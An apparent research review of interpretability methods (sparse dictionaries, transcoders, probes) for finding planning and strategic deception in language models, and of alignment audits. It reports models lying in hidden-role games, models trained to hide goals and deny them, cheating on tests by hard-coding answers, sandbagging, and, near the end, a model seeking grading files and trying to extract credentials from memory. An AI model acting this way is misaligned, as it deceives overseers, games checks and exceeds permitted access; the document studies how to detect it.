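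To test for forward planning, the team suppressed the sound latents at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so these latents influence a word that comes much later. To test for backward planning, the team removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each line. The new rhyme appeared about equally often in both, which suggests that the model had not chosen the earlier words of the steered line to lead up to it.

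The larger models showed a few signs of preparation over shorter distances. In some couplets, for instance, a latent for writing "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". Steering with such latents in ordinary stories sometimes produced the whole phrase. Hanna and Ameisen still conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare, even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

### Planning and improvising in Gemma-2-2B

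Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar definition into a partly automated test. A latent counts as planning for a later word if its direction promotes that word and if suppressing the latent changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later word disappear.

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no latent passed the test. Latents for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" only when the model reached the last word. The team describes this as improvisation.

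It also applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. It classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one task, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A latent for "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits". When this latent was suppressed, the model wrote a program that never sorted the list and gave wrong answers.

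Another case counted as planning is much less convincing. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, and the earliest planning latent for the "2" in the formula was active on the word "find" in the instruction. A token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, and the instruction specified what to find only after that word, so the latent could not have represented a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing it still changed the program, which shows that the test can classify a general influence on the output as a plan.

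The search can also miss plans that the dictionary fails to capture or spreads across several latents, because it considers only SAE latents that individually promote the later word. The team also excluded cases where the later word already appeared in the prompt, since a latent for it might reflect what the model had read rather than a plan. The circuits searched were large, with 20,000 to 30,000 latent activations across all layers and tokens needed to recover about 60 per cent of the model's score for a single token.

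### Do rhymes require a transcoder?

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, argues that transcoders can reveal planning that other methods miss. In Gemma 2 2B, six other methods of redirecting rhymes never made the target word the model's top prediction, but intervening on transcoder latents sometimes worked well. In one poem, suppressing latents for the sound "out" and injecting a latent for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46 per cent.

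However, the comparison is unfair. Four of the six failed methods also injected transcoder latents, but selected them differently. Only two used no dictionary. One added the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds, and the other replaced the whole activation with one from another poem. The successful method also suppressed the natural rhyme first, which none of the six did.

Jacopin also judged the failed methods by whether the target became the top prediction, but judged the successful one by the target's probability. Even on this easier measure, transcoder latents usually had very weak effects. The injected word's probability stayed below one in a million in 98 of 136 combinations of poem and replacement rhyme, and reached 10 per cent in only nine.

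Jacopin published a corrected version in July 2026. The intervention works at the last token of the prompt and has no effect at the line break, where Haiku plans. It therefore changes the probability of the very next word, so the result does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning. The revision also narrows the claim that transcoders are necessary, which now covers only the six methods tested.

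Jacopin traces the decision to attention heads. When he changed the latents, one head in layer 21 shifted the most of the model's 208 heads. Its attention to the supposed planning position fell from 0.32 to 0.27. This measurement came from a single poem. The head responds to the intervention, but Jacopin did not switch it off to test whether the rhyme depends on it.

Jacopin also searched a dictionary of 2.5 million latents for ones specific to programming or cooking and found none. The apparent matches had everyday meanings, such as "long" as an ordinary adjective and "stock" as in the stock market. But the search found only latents whose output directions closely match a single word, so it could have missed others with important roles. Nainani and colleagues, using other dictionaries for the same family of models, did find latents that changed how the model wrote code.

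### Steering without a dictionary

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) redirected rhymes with a much simpler method. They averaged the activations for lines ending in one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they added this difference at the last word of the first line, most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

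The method also worked on questions. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale", for example, made the model more likely to answer "whale" and to write "a" instead of "an" before it. The choice of article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning occurs even in models with one billion parameters. The redirected rhymes alone are weak evidence for this, because adding a vector at the last word of the first line, usually in an early layer, may only make the model treat that line as ending in another sound. The model would then rhyme with the new sound even if it didn't choose the rhyming word until it had to write it.

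A further experiment gives better evidence. The team removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model complete what remained. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the models produced the new sound about as often as they produced the original sound for normal lines. The middle of the line therefore helps set up the ending.

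Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3, and Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models. A difference between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed each line, which could have hidden a modest advantage for the better-prepared line.

### When a model has information but does not use it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information probes can find in models with the information models use. They trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

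They then replaced the activations at one token, in all layers, with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The table gives how often the second line switched to the new rhyme:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information at the line break. There, this information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads reproduced about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast between models is large.

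Maar and colleagues found much the same pattern. In their tests, steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In four examples from Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering on the words the model produced next.

These results matter for dictionaries as well as probes. An SAE for Llama-3.1-70B might have a well-labelled latent for the coming rhyme that is active at the line break but has almost no effect on the second line. In a model that attends back to the first line, part of the mechanism is in the attention patterns, which an SAE doesn't take as input.

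### How far these plans extend

The language-model studies mostly examine plans for a single word or sound a short distance ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word comes on average about eight tokens after the line break. Such a plan does not require the model to choose a series of actions, predict how someone will respond, or revise the plan when an action fails.

The models are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. They suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have chosen wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage it more, since a bad early choice then affects everything that follows. The strongest current models have had a lot of this training, so the lack of long plans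 in small Qwen models is weak evidence that the strongest models can't make them.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Networks trained on games provide evidence of longer plans. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search and found that it looks ahead in certain positions. According to a summary by Nainani and colleagues, probes could identify the best moves up to three moves ahead, counting each player's move separately.

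Leela's network is a transformer, like the language models discussed here. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its training strongly favours looking ahead, because the network learns to match how often a search explored each move. But according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead, so a network may not follow a plan found inside it.

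In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Nainani and colleagues report that the agent's internal state encodes the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

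*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found an even longer plan. The network's internal state predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and interventions showed that this representation influences those actions. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a puzzle. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute, and the team showed that training encourages this pacing.

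Neural networks can therefore learn to form plans much longer than a line of verse. The researchers were able to find these plans with tools built for each game because a game's rules largely determine what a plan must contain. Nobody has a comparable description of what an assistant's plan to deceive its users would contain.

Games would also be a good test of sparse dictionaries. Researchers could train a dictionary on one of these networks and check whether its latents reveal the plan that probes have already found. In Leela, a sequence of moves involves several squares, so an SAE that encodes each square separately would probably describe the sequence in pieces. An analyst might find a latent for "a piece will move here" on each square without seeing the order of the moves or the reason for them.

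### From planned words to strategies

Planned words are unusually easy to find, so the rabbit example doesn't show that transcoders would also reveal a model's strategies. Dictionaries already contain latents for many common words, and a model can use the same latent for a word it is reading and a word it plans to write. The planned word also appears in the output, so an analyst can trace backwards from it.

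A strategy such as "keep the user from checking the records" may never produce a word that identifies it. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this problem and suggest first finding a direction in activation space that corresponds to a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation, then tracing back from it. This could work, but someone has to suspect the action before drawing the graph.

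A strategy might also leave little trace on the tokens between where it is stored and where it is used. The Qwen models start the second line of a couplet without an obvious plan, then retrieve the rhyme near the end. A model could similarly store an instruction or goal at an earlier token and retrieve it only when it becomes relevant. An analyst monitoring the latents on the tokens in between would see nothing unusual. To find the strategy, they would have to examine the earlier token and the attention that later reads from it.

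Planned words are often hard to find, but that does not show that strategies must be invisible to dictionaries either. Some of the negative results come from models that probably had no plan for a dictionary to find. The smallest Qwen models, for example, always wrote "a" and seldom had any planning latents active.

Some strategies may be easier to find than planned words. An aim that affects a long conversation could be active on hundreds of tokens, giving an analyst many chances to notice it, while Haiku's "rabbit" plan was active on one. If the model represents the aim along a single direction, one latent could capture it. Studies of rhyming can't show whether models represent deceptive aims this way. That requires experiments in which a model deceives someone and researchers know it is doing so.

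## Tests on strategic deception

Testing whether a dictionary reveals deception requires some idea of what deception involves. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls deception strategic when a system consistently tries to give someone a false belief because of what that belief will achieve. To do this, a model has to represent the truth, its listener's beliefs and the goal a false belief would serve, and it has to choose to mislead.

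Whether a statement is deceptive depends on how it relates to the speaker's beliefs and aims. In a game, a player who secretly leads the Fascist side is being deceptive when they say "I am a Liberal". The same sentence would be true from a player who really is a Liberal, a mistake from one who had misread the rules, and dialogue in a novel.

### Why there may be no deception latent

A small example shows why this matters for a dictionary. Let t be 1 if the model takes itself to be the leader and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if it claims to be the leader and −1 if it denies it. The model lies when t and s differ. If the activation stores t and s along separate directions and nothing else about the matter, a linear probe for lying can only compute

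αt + βs + γ

for some fixed α, β and γ. The two lies score α − β + γ and −α + β + γ, which add up to 2γ. The two honest answers score α + β + γ and −α − β + γ, which also add up to 2γ. So whatever the weights, the probe cannot score both lies higher than both honest answers.

A dictionary with latents for t and s would reconstruct this activation perfectly, but an analyst would have to compare the two latents to notice the lie. A single latent could detect one kind of lie, since t − s − 1 is positive only when the leader denies being the leader. But that latent would not detect lies about anything else, and training would produce it only if the combination were common enough. A latent for lying in general requires the model to compare what it represents as true with what it outputs and write the result along one direction. The model may also make this comparison in attention, as Haiku does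 when it checks the colour of a banana, in which case the latents show at most the outcome.

In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) use "simple correspondence" to mean that one internal variable matches one mental state. They think much of the work on SAEs assumes this correspondence. Refusal seems to work this way, because a single direction reliably makes models refuse requests. They expect deception to be more complicated, built from simpler abilities such as modelling the world, oneself and the user, and they hope that at least some of these abilities have their own internal variables.

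The model may also contain nothing that corresponds to deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no variable for them, because each one results from its search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly like this, and use the example only to show that a program can behave predictably without a variable for the behaviour. If a model's deception arose in this way, no dictionary of any size would contain a general latent for it.

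A latent labelled "deception" isn't enough to show whether a model is deceiving someone. The label probably comes from texts about deception, such as spy stories, fraud trials and accusations, and a competent lie doesn't read like any of these.

### Labelled latents in a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such latents with a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. The model plays the Fascist Leader in a five-player game and receives an invented record of the first five rounds. In the sixth round, the other players nominate it for president, and its side wins if it takes office. Two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders.

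All 38 models tested lied at least once. So did all six that played a version with snails and slugs in place of the political language. Some models planned the lie in their written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it could lie because the system could not check.

The team then examined Gemma Scope latents whose automatic labels related to deception. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

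For the steering tests, the team used Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They picked more than 100 latents by hand, mostly with labels about deception, lying, scheming or identity, and turned them up or down while the model played the snail version. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning a latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way up or down did not change this. Steering did work on simpler subjects. For example, turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

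DeLeeuw and colleagues report some exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but left the model barely coherent. Turning up a latent labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Steering a latent for people falling for tricks could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. So steering sometimes changed whether the model lied, but the labels were a poor guide to which latents would do it.

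### How much the silence shows

The behavioural result is less striking than it sounds, because the prompt opens with an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win". DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. They also ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some of the records when a hosting service closed.

The latent results also have weaknesses. Some of the lies that the team ran through Gemma came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker. Gemma was only reading GPT-4's lies, so those texts could not show how its latents behave when Gemma itself deceives someone. The steering result is also hard to interpret without knowing which latents were active beforehand. If the labelled latents were as inactive in Llama as they were in Gemma, suppressing them removed almost no activity. And if the lie depended on many latents,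 changing them one at a time might never have stopped it.

Two other studies show that SAEs can detect deception in some cases. In *Among Us* (2025), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play a game in which impostors lie to their crewmates. They found two SAE latents that detected deception well, but steering with them didn't make the model lie less. The latents may have tracked a consequence of the deception, or only one of several causes.

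*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a different intervention that succeeded on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that DeLeeuw and colleagues had failed to make honest. Steering the two impostors in *Among Us* with an honesty vector reduced their side's win rate from 51 per cent to 5 per cent with one steering method and to 20 per cent with another, without a measurable loss of ability. Both the game and the steering method differed from those DeLeeuw and colleagues used, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that Llama's activations contain a direction that influences honesty, and that searching the labels for "deception" was a bad way to find it.

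### Separating traders from refusers

DeLeeuw and colleagues also report a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They wrote 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, using phrases from the earlier stockbroker experiment. They sorted a compressed Llama 70B model's answers into trades made, trades found but not made, and refusals, which were the majority. This time they ignored the labels and compared all the latents. In plots of latent activity, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters, using SAEs for both 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

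The labels of the latents that separated the groups best in the smaller model explain a good deal:

- quantity fields in structured data
- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns

One would expect these results if the latents distinguished trade orders from refusals. In the original experiment, the deception came later, when the broker hid the reason for the trade from its manager. The "deceptive" group here would include a model that trades on a tip and admits it, even though it has deceived nobody.

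The statistics are weak too. With about 65,000 latents and 149 prompts, some latents will differ between the groups by luck. If a difference of a given size occurs by chance once in a thousand comparisons, about 65 latents would show it even with no real effect. A plot of clusters doesn't correct for this, and the team reports no accuracy on held-out prompts. The experiment shows that unlabelled latents hold information about what a model is doing, which was never much in doubt, but it isn't evidence that they detect deception.

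### Four kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B

In a better-controlled comparison, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained the same kinds of probe on raw activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and on 131,072 SAE latents for that layer. The training data included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The paper tested the probes on four sets of lies from an existing benchmark. In one set, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as being human. In another, it denies knowing a user's gender. In the last two, which involve dangerous subjects, the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one.

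They also trained a probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, to estimate how well any probe could do. This one read the activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The table gives AUCs for this probe and for ordinary logistic regression trained on the other lies:

| Lie | Other lies, raw | Other lies, latents | Same kind, raw | Same kind, latents |
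|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Picks a wrong answer | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denies dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Latents detected lies about as well as raw activations, mostly because both were close to chance. Training probes on the kind of lie they were tested on improved detection, and this mattered far more than the choice of representation. The follow-up question doesn't explain the improvement, because probes that used it but were trained on other lies scored between 0.41 and 0.58.

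How much probe performance differed between raw activations and latents depended somewhat on the kind of lie. For false claims about the model itself, a very simple probe, which uses only the difference between the average honest and average deceptive example, scored 0.53 on activations and 0.63 on latents. For denials of dangerous knowledge, every probe scored 0.02 to 0.06 lower on latents. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

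An AUC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, because the probe tends to rate honest answers about dangerous knowledge as more deceptive than the lies. On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the same kind of probe scored 0.13. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the direction learned from plain fabrications is reversed for these denials, although they note how different the training and test data are. A probe trained on the right examples could still detect the lies, and the dictionary had preserved nearly all the information it needed to do so.

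The probe results in the last two columns are optimistic upper bounds. The probes may have learned accidental patterns in each test set, so their success shows that the latents separate these particular examples, but not that the latents represent lying.

### What linear probes find

The strongest early evidence for probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), they trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest and deceptive, and reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on examples of strategic deception that were not in the training data. These results were evidence that deception might have a fairly simple representation.

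Later results have been much more mixed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used four of the same datasets with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUC of 0.71 on a stockbroker's report about an insider trade and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance in tests. Probes trained directly on those two datasets scored 0.94 and 0.87, using only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most. The information needed to detect deception was therefore present in those directions, but training on role-playing produced a probe with the wrong direction.

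Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe each of the 100 directions and judge which would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions scored 0.88 on the insider-trading report, but only 0.66 on underperformance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use descriptions of latents, because automatic descriptions helped to find a better detector. However, the descriptions were used to choose directions for a trained probe, which is easier than replacing the probe.

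A probe can also detect something other than what it is named for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* considers training data in which the instructions always prescribe the true answer. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer are then the same probe, because their training labels are identical. In a deceptive context the two answers are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for detecting them must add up to exactly one. Earlier studies had reported that the AUCs of truth probes fell to about 0.37 after further training or under deceptive prompts. Such a result may mean that the probe was partly detecting the prescribed answer all along, and that the model's representation of the truth is intact.

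Researchers disagree about how much different lies have in common. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on one family of models that detects deception in two others, and a probe trained on English lies that perfectly detects lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that choosing the best single one raises the average AUC by only 0.03, while matching probes to types of deception after seeing the results raises it by 0.11. Both could be right if saying something false on instruction has a shared direction that is only partly involved in other forms of deception.

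A probe can also have a high AUC and still miss many deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 57 per cent of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 19 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent. The activations came from one model reading the actions of another, so this too tests recognition of deception in a text.

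### When the same denial is a lie in one model and true in another

An experiment in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the relation described above. It used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version, for example, invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety. The team asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and honest from another, with no difference in the visible text.

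The probes were trained on about 150,000 transcripts. In almost all of them, the text itself shows whether a statement is false. After each denial, the team added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions. For two trained to hide a belief about the user's gender, it was 0.81 and 0.83. For the last, trained to underperform in mathematics, it was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this version may not have believed it had the goal until then.

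One version of the model promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its false denials to them and 2 per cent of its denials to free-tier users. The team interprets this to mean that the model doesn't have the goal when it serves free-tier users, and so isn't lying to them. If so, a detector can correctly report no deception in one conversation even when the same weights would pursue a hidden goal in another.

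These probes are more complex than linear ones. The main one is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. In a separate test, the team used a hint to push models into changing an answer they had given consistently. Probes that combined layers and tokens did better than those that read one layer and one token at a time. This is consistent with the parts of a lie being spread across layers and tokens, in which case a dictionary that encodes each token of one layer separately might not capture the lie as a whole.

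The test included only lies that a monitor had flagged in the model's written reasoning. The probe didn't see that reasoning, but the test still leaves out lies the model never put into words. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. The follow-up question may also prompt the model to compare its answer with its beliefs, which would create the variable the probe reads. That may not matter to an auditor, but it leaves open whether the variable exists while the model is lying.

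### The shortage of known examples

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to testing for strategic deception is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as such. A stick insect deceives predators without choosing to, and a dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the other player will think. To tell the bluff from the other two cases, researchers have to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes, which most tests of language models don't do.

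Role-play also complicates these tests. In one widely used benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about the agent's ramrod posture and professional calm. It was apparently writing fiction, not misleading its real user. The same doubt applies to the stockbroker, who has a name and an elaborate persona, and to the Fascist Leader in *The Secret Agenda*.

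Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise, and concluded that its belief about itself had probably changed. The comparison by Moustafa and colleagues includes false claims about the model's identity, which the model may also have believed. It is also unclear whether their harmful-question sets test deception. On an earlier version of one set, Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

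A model trained to hold a known secret is a useful test case only if the training worked. *Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveys seven families of such models and finds evidence that some may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A model's written reasoning gives better evidence of intent, but tests that rely on it can miss deception that the model doesn't put into words. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements that the model believes to be false. This is easier to establish than intent, but it leaves out deception through true statements, which a careful deceiver would often use.

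An inactive deception latent is therefore more ambiguous than a missing latent for a London borough. The dictionary may have failed, or the model may not have been deceiving anyone.

### Lost, scattered or misread?

Misreading is the most likely explanation for the results with labelled latents in *The Secret Agenda*. The latents mostly didn't activate when their labels suggested they would, and the few that did affect lying had labels that nobody would have searched for first. Scattering probably contributes too. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* reports dozens of latents involved in a single trained secret, and a lie that consists of a mismatch between two latents is scattered by definition. There is little evidence of outright loss so far. Probes on latents nearly matched probes on activations for all four kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B, though the small, consistent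 gap for denials of dangerous knowledge could be a sign of loss.

The models with hidden goals would allow a much better test. Researchers could train a dictionary on one of them, check by its behaviour that it holds the relevant belief, and collect identical denials that are lies in some cases and honest in others. They would then train several detectors on one set of topics and test them on another:

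| Result | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe works on the activations but not on the reconstructions or latents | Lost |
| A probe on many latents works, but no single latent does | Scattered |
| A single latent works, but its label concerns something else | Misread |
| Only a probe that combines several tokens works | Partly outside the input |

If no detector worked, the failure could not be attributed to the dictionary unless someone found a better probe. The researchers should run each test with and without a follow-up question, to find out whether the model represents the lie while generating it or computes it only when asked.

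Detecting lies with the dictionary's latents would not by itself show which information the model uses to lie. To test that, researchers could split a direction that makes the model confess into the part that the dictionary reproduces and the part that it drops. If adding only the dropped part still made the model confess, the dictionary would have lost information that matters to the lie, even if its latents detected the lie well.

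## Audits of released models

In an auditing game, one team plants an objective or behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first team knows what it planted, the game can measure how often a whole audit succeeds. Developers also audit their own new models. Nobody knows whether there is anything to find in them, but these audits show what dictionaries contribute when a capable model is doing realistic work.

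### A planted objective

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's target as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly tries to exploit its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a harmless preference for recipes containing chocolate and a harmful aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

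*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in this game and in a later version depended crucially on access to the training data, which included the documents about the study.

In a later version of the audit, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which makes it easier to isolate what SAEs contribute. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on general data, and it did not reliably help, whichever other tools the agents had. In their reports, the agents cited latents for individual habits, such as putting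 chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

A dictionary trained on text describing the secret could supply the missing latent, so its absence was not a structural limit. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents. If a model developed an objective through reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents to train on.

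### Comparing tools on 56 models

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on a wider range of targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained every version not to confess to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The four combinations of training for each behaviour gave 56 models.

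The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with chat alone. The best three tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, for example to make the target continue raw text or write the user's next message, and none used the target's internals. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of target.

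SAEs did help in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. For one version of it, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about specific policies. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 audits. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool provides a good clue that the agent fails to use.

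The design of the SAE tool may also have limited its performance. Goodfire made the dictionary for the original Llama, so it might have had no latent for a direction that a model acquired along with its hidden behaviour. The tool also read activations only from 50 generic prompts. Those prompts would have contained nothing to trigger flattery in a model that flattered only Anthropic researchers, and no tool that read or altered activations helped to find that behaviour. But generic prompts can't be the whole explanation, because activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) also used 50 generic prompts and did better. The oracles read an earlier layer, so the comparison isn't exact.

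Finally, the tool discarded tokens whose active latents had no common theme. This removes noise, but it could also remove evidence of a lie that appears only as a mismatch between two unrelated latents.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the first large-scale use of SAE latents to monitor an Anthropic model during training. The team trained one SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then listed concepts including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested. For each concept, an automated process built pairs of contrasting examples and used them to find matching latents. The team added latents that had stood out in individual transcripts.

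Late in training, the pipeline regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work and recorded each chosen latent's highest activation. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People reviewed the most worrying remaining clusters.

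The threshold is relative, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves. Each latent flags about 1 per cent of transcripts even if all of them are innocent, provided they resemble the comparison set. With 50 independent latents, about 40 per cent of innocent transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The audit therefore relies mostly on filtering to remove false positives. The threshold also favours strong activity, which may never occur when a general latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, or when a belief is spread across several latents.

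In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active as it searched. The latent was useful because it singled out a transcript worth reading from a very large collection. But the search commands were visible in the transcript, so this case doesn't show that the latent can reveal a strategy the text conceals.

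### Evidence about intent

It is harder to establish what the model understood about its actions. In one session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials to sign the change and reported this. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

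Latents for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. A security engineer doing authorised work would also think about leaks and unsafe code.

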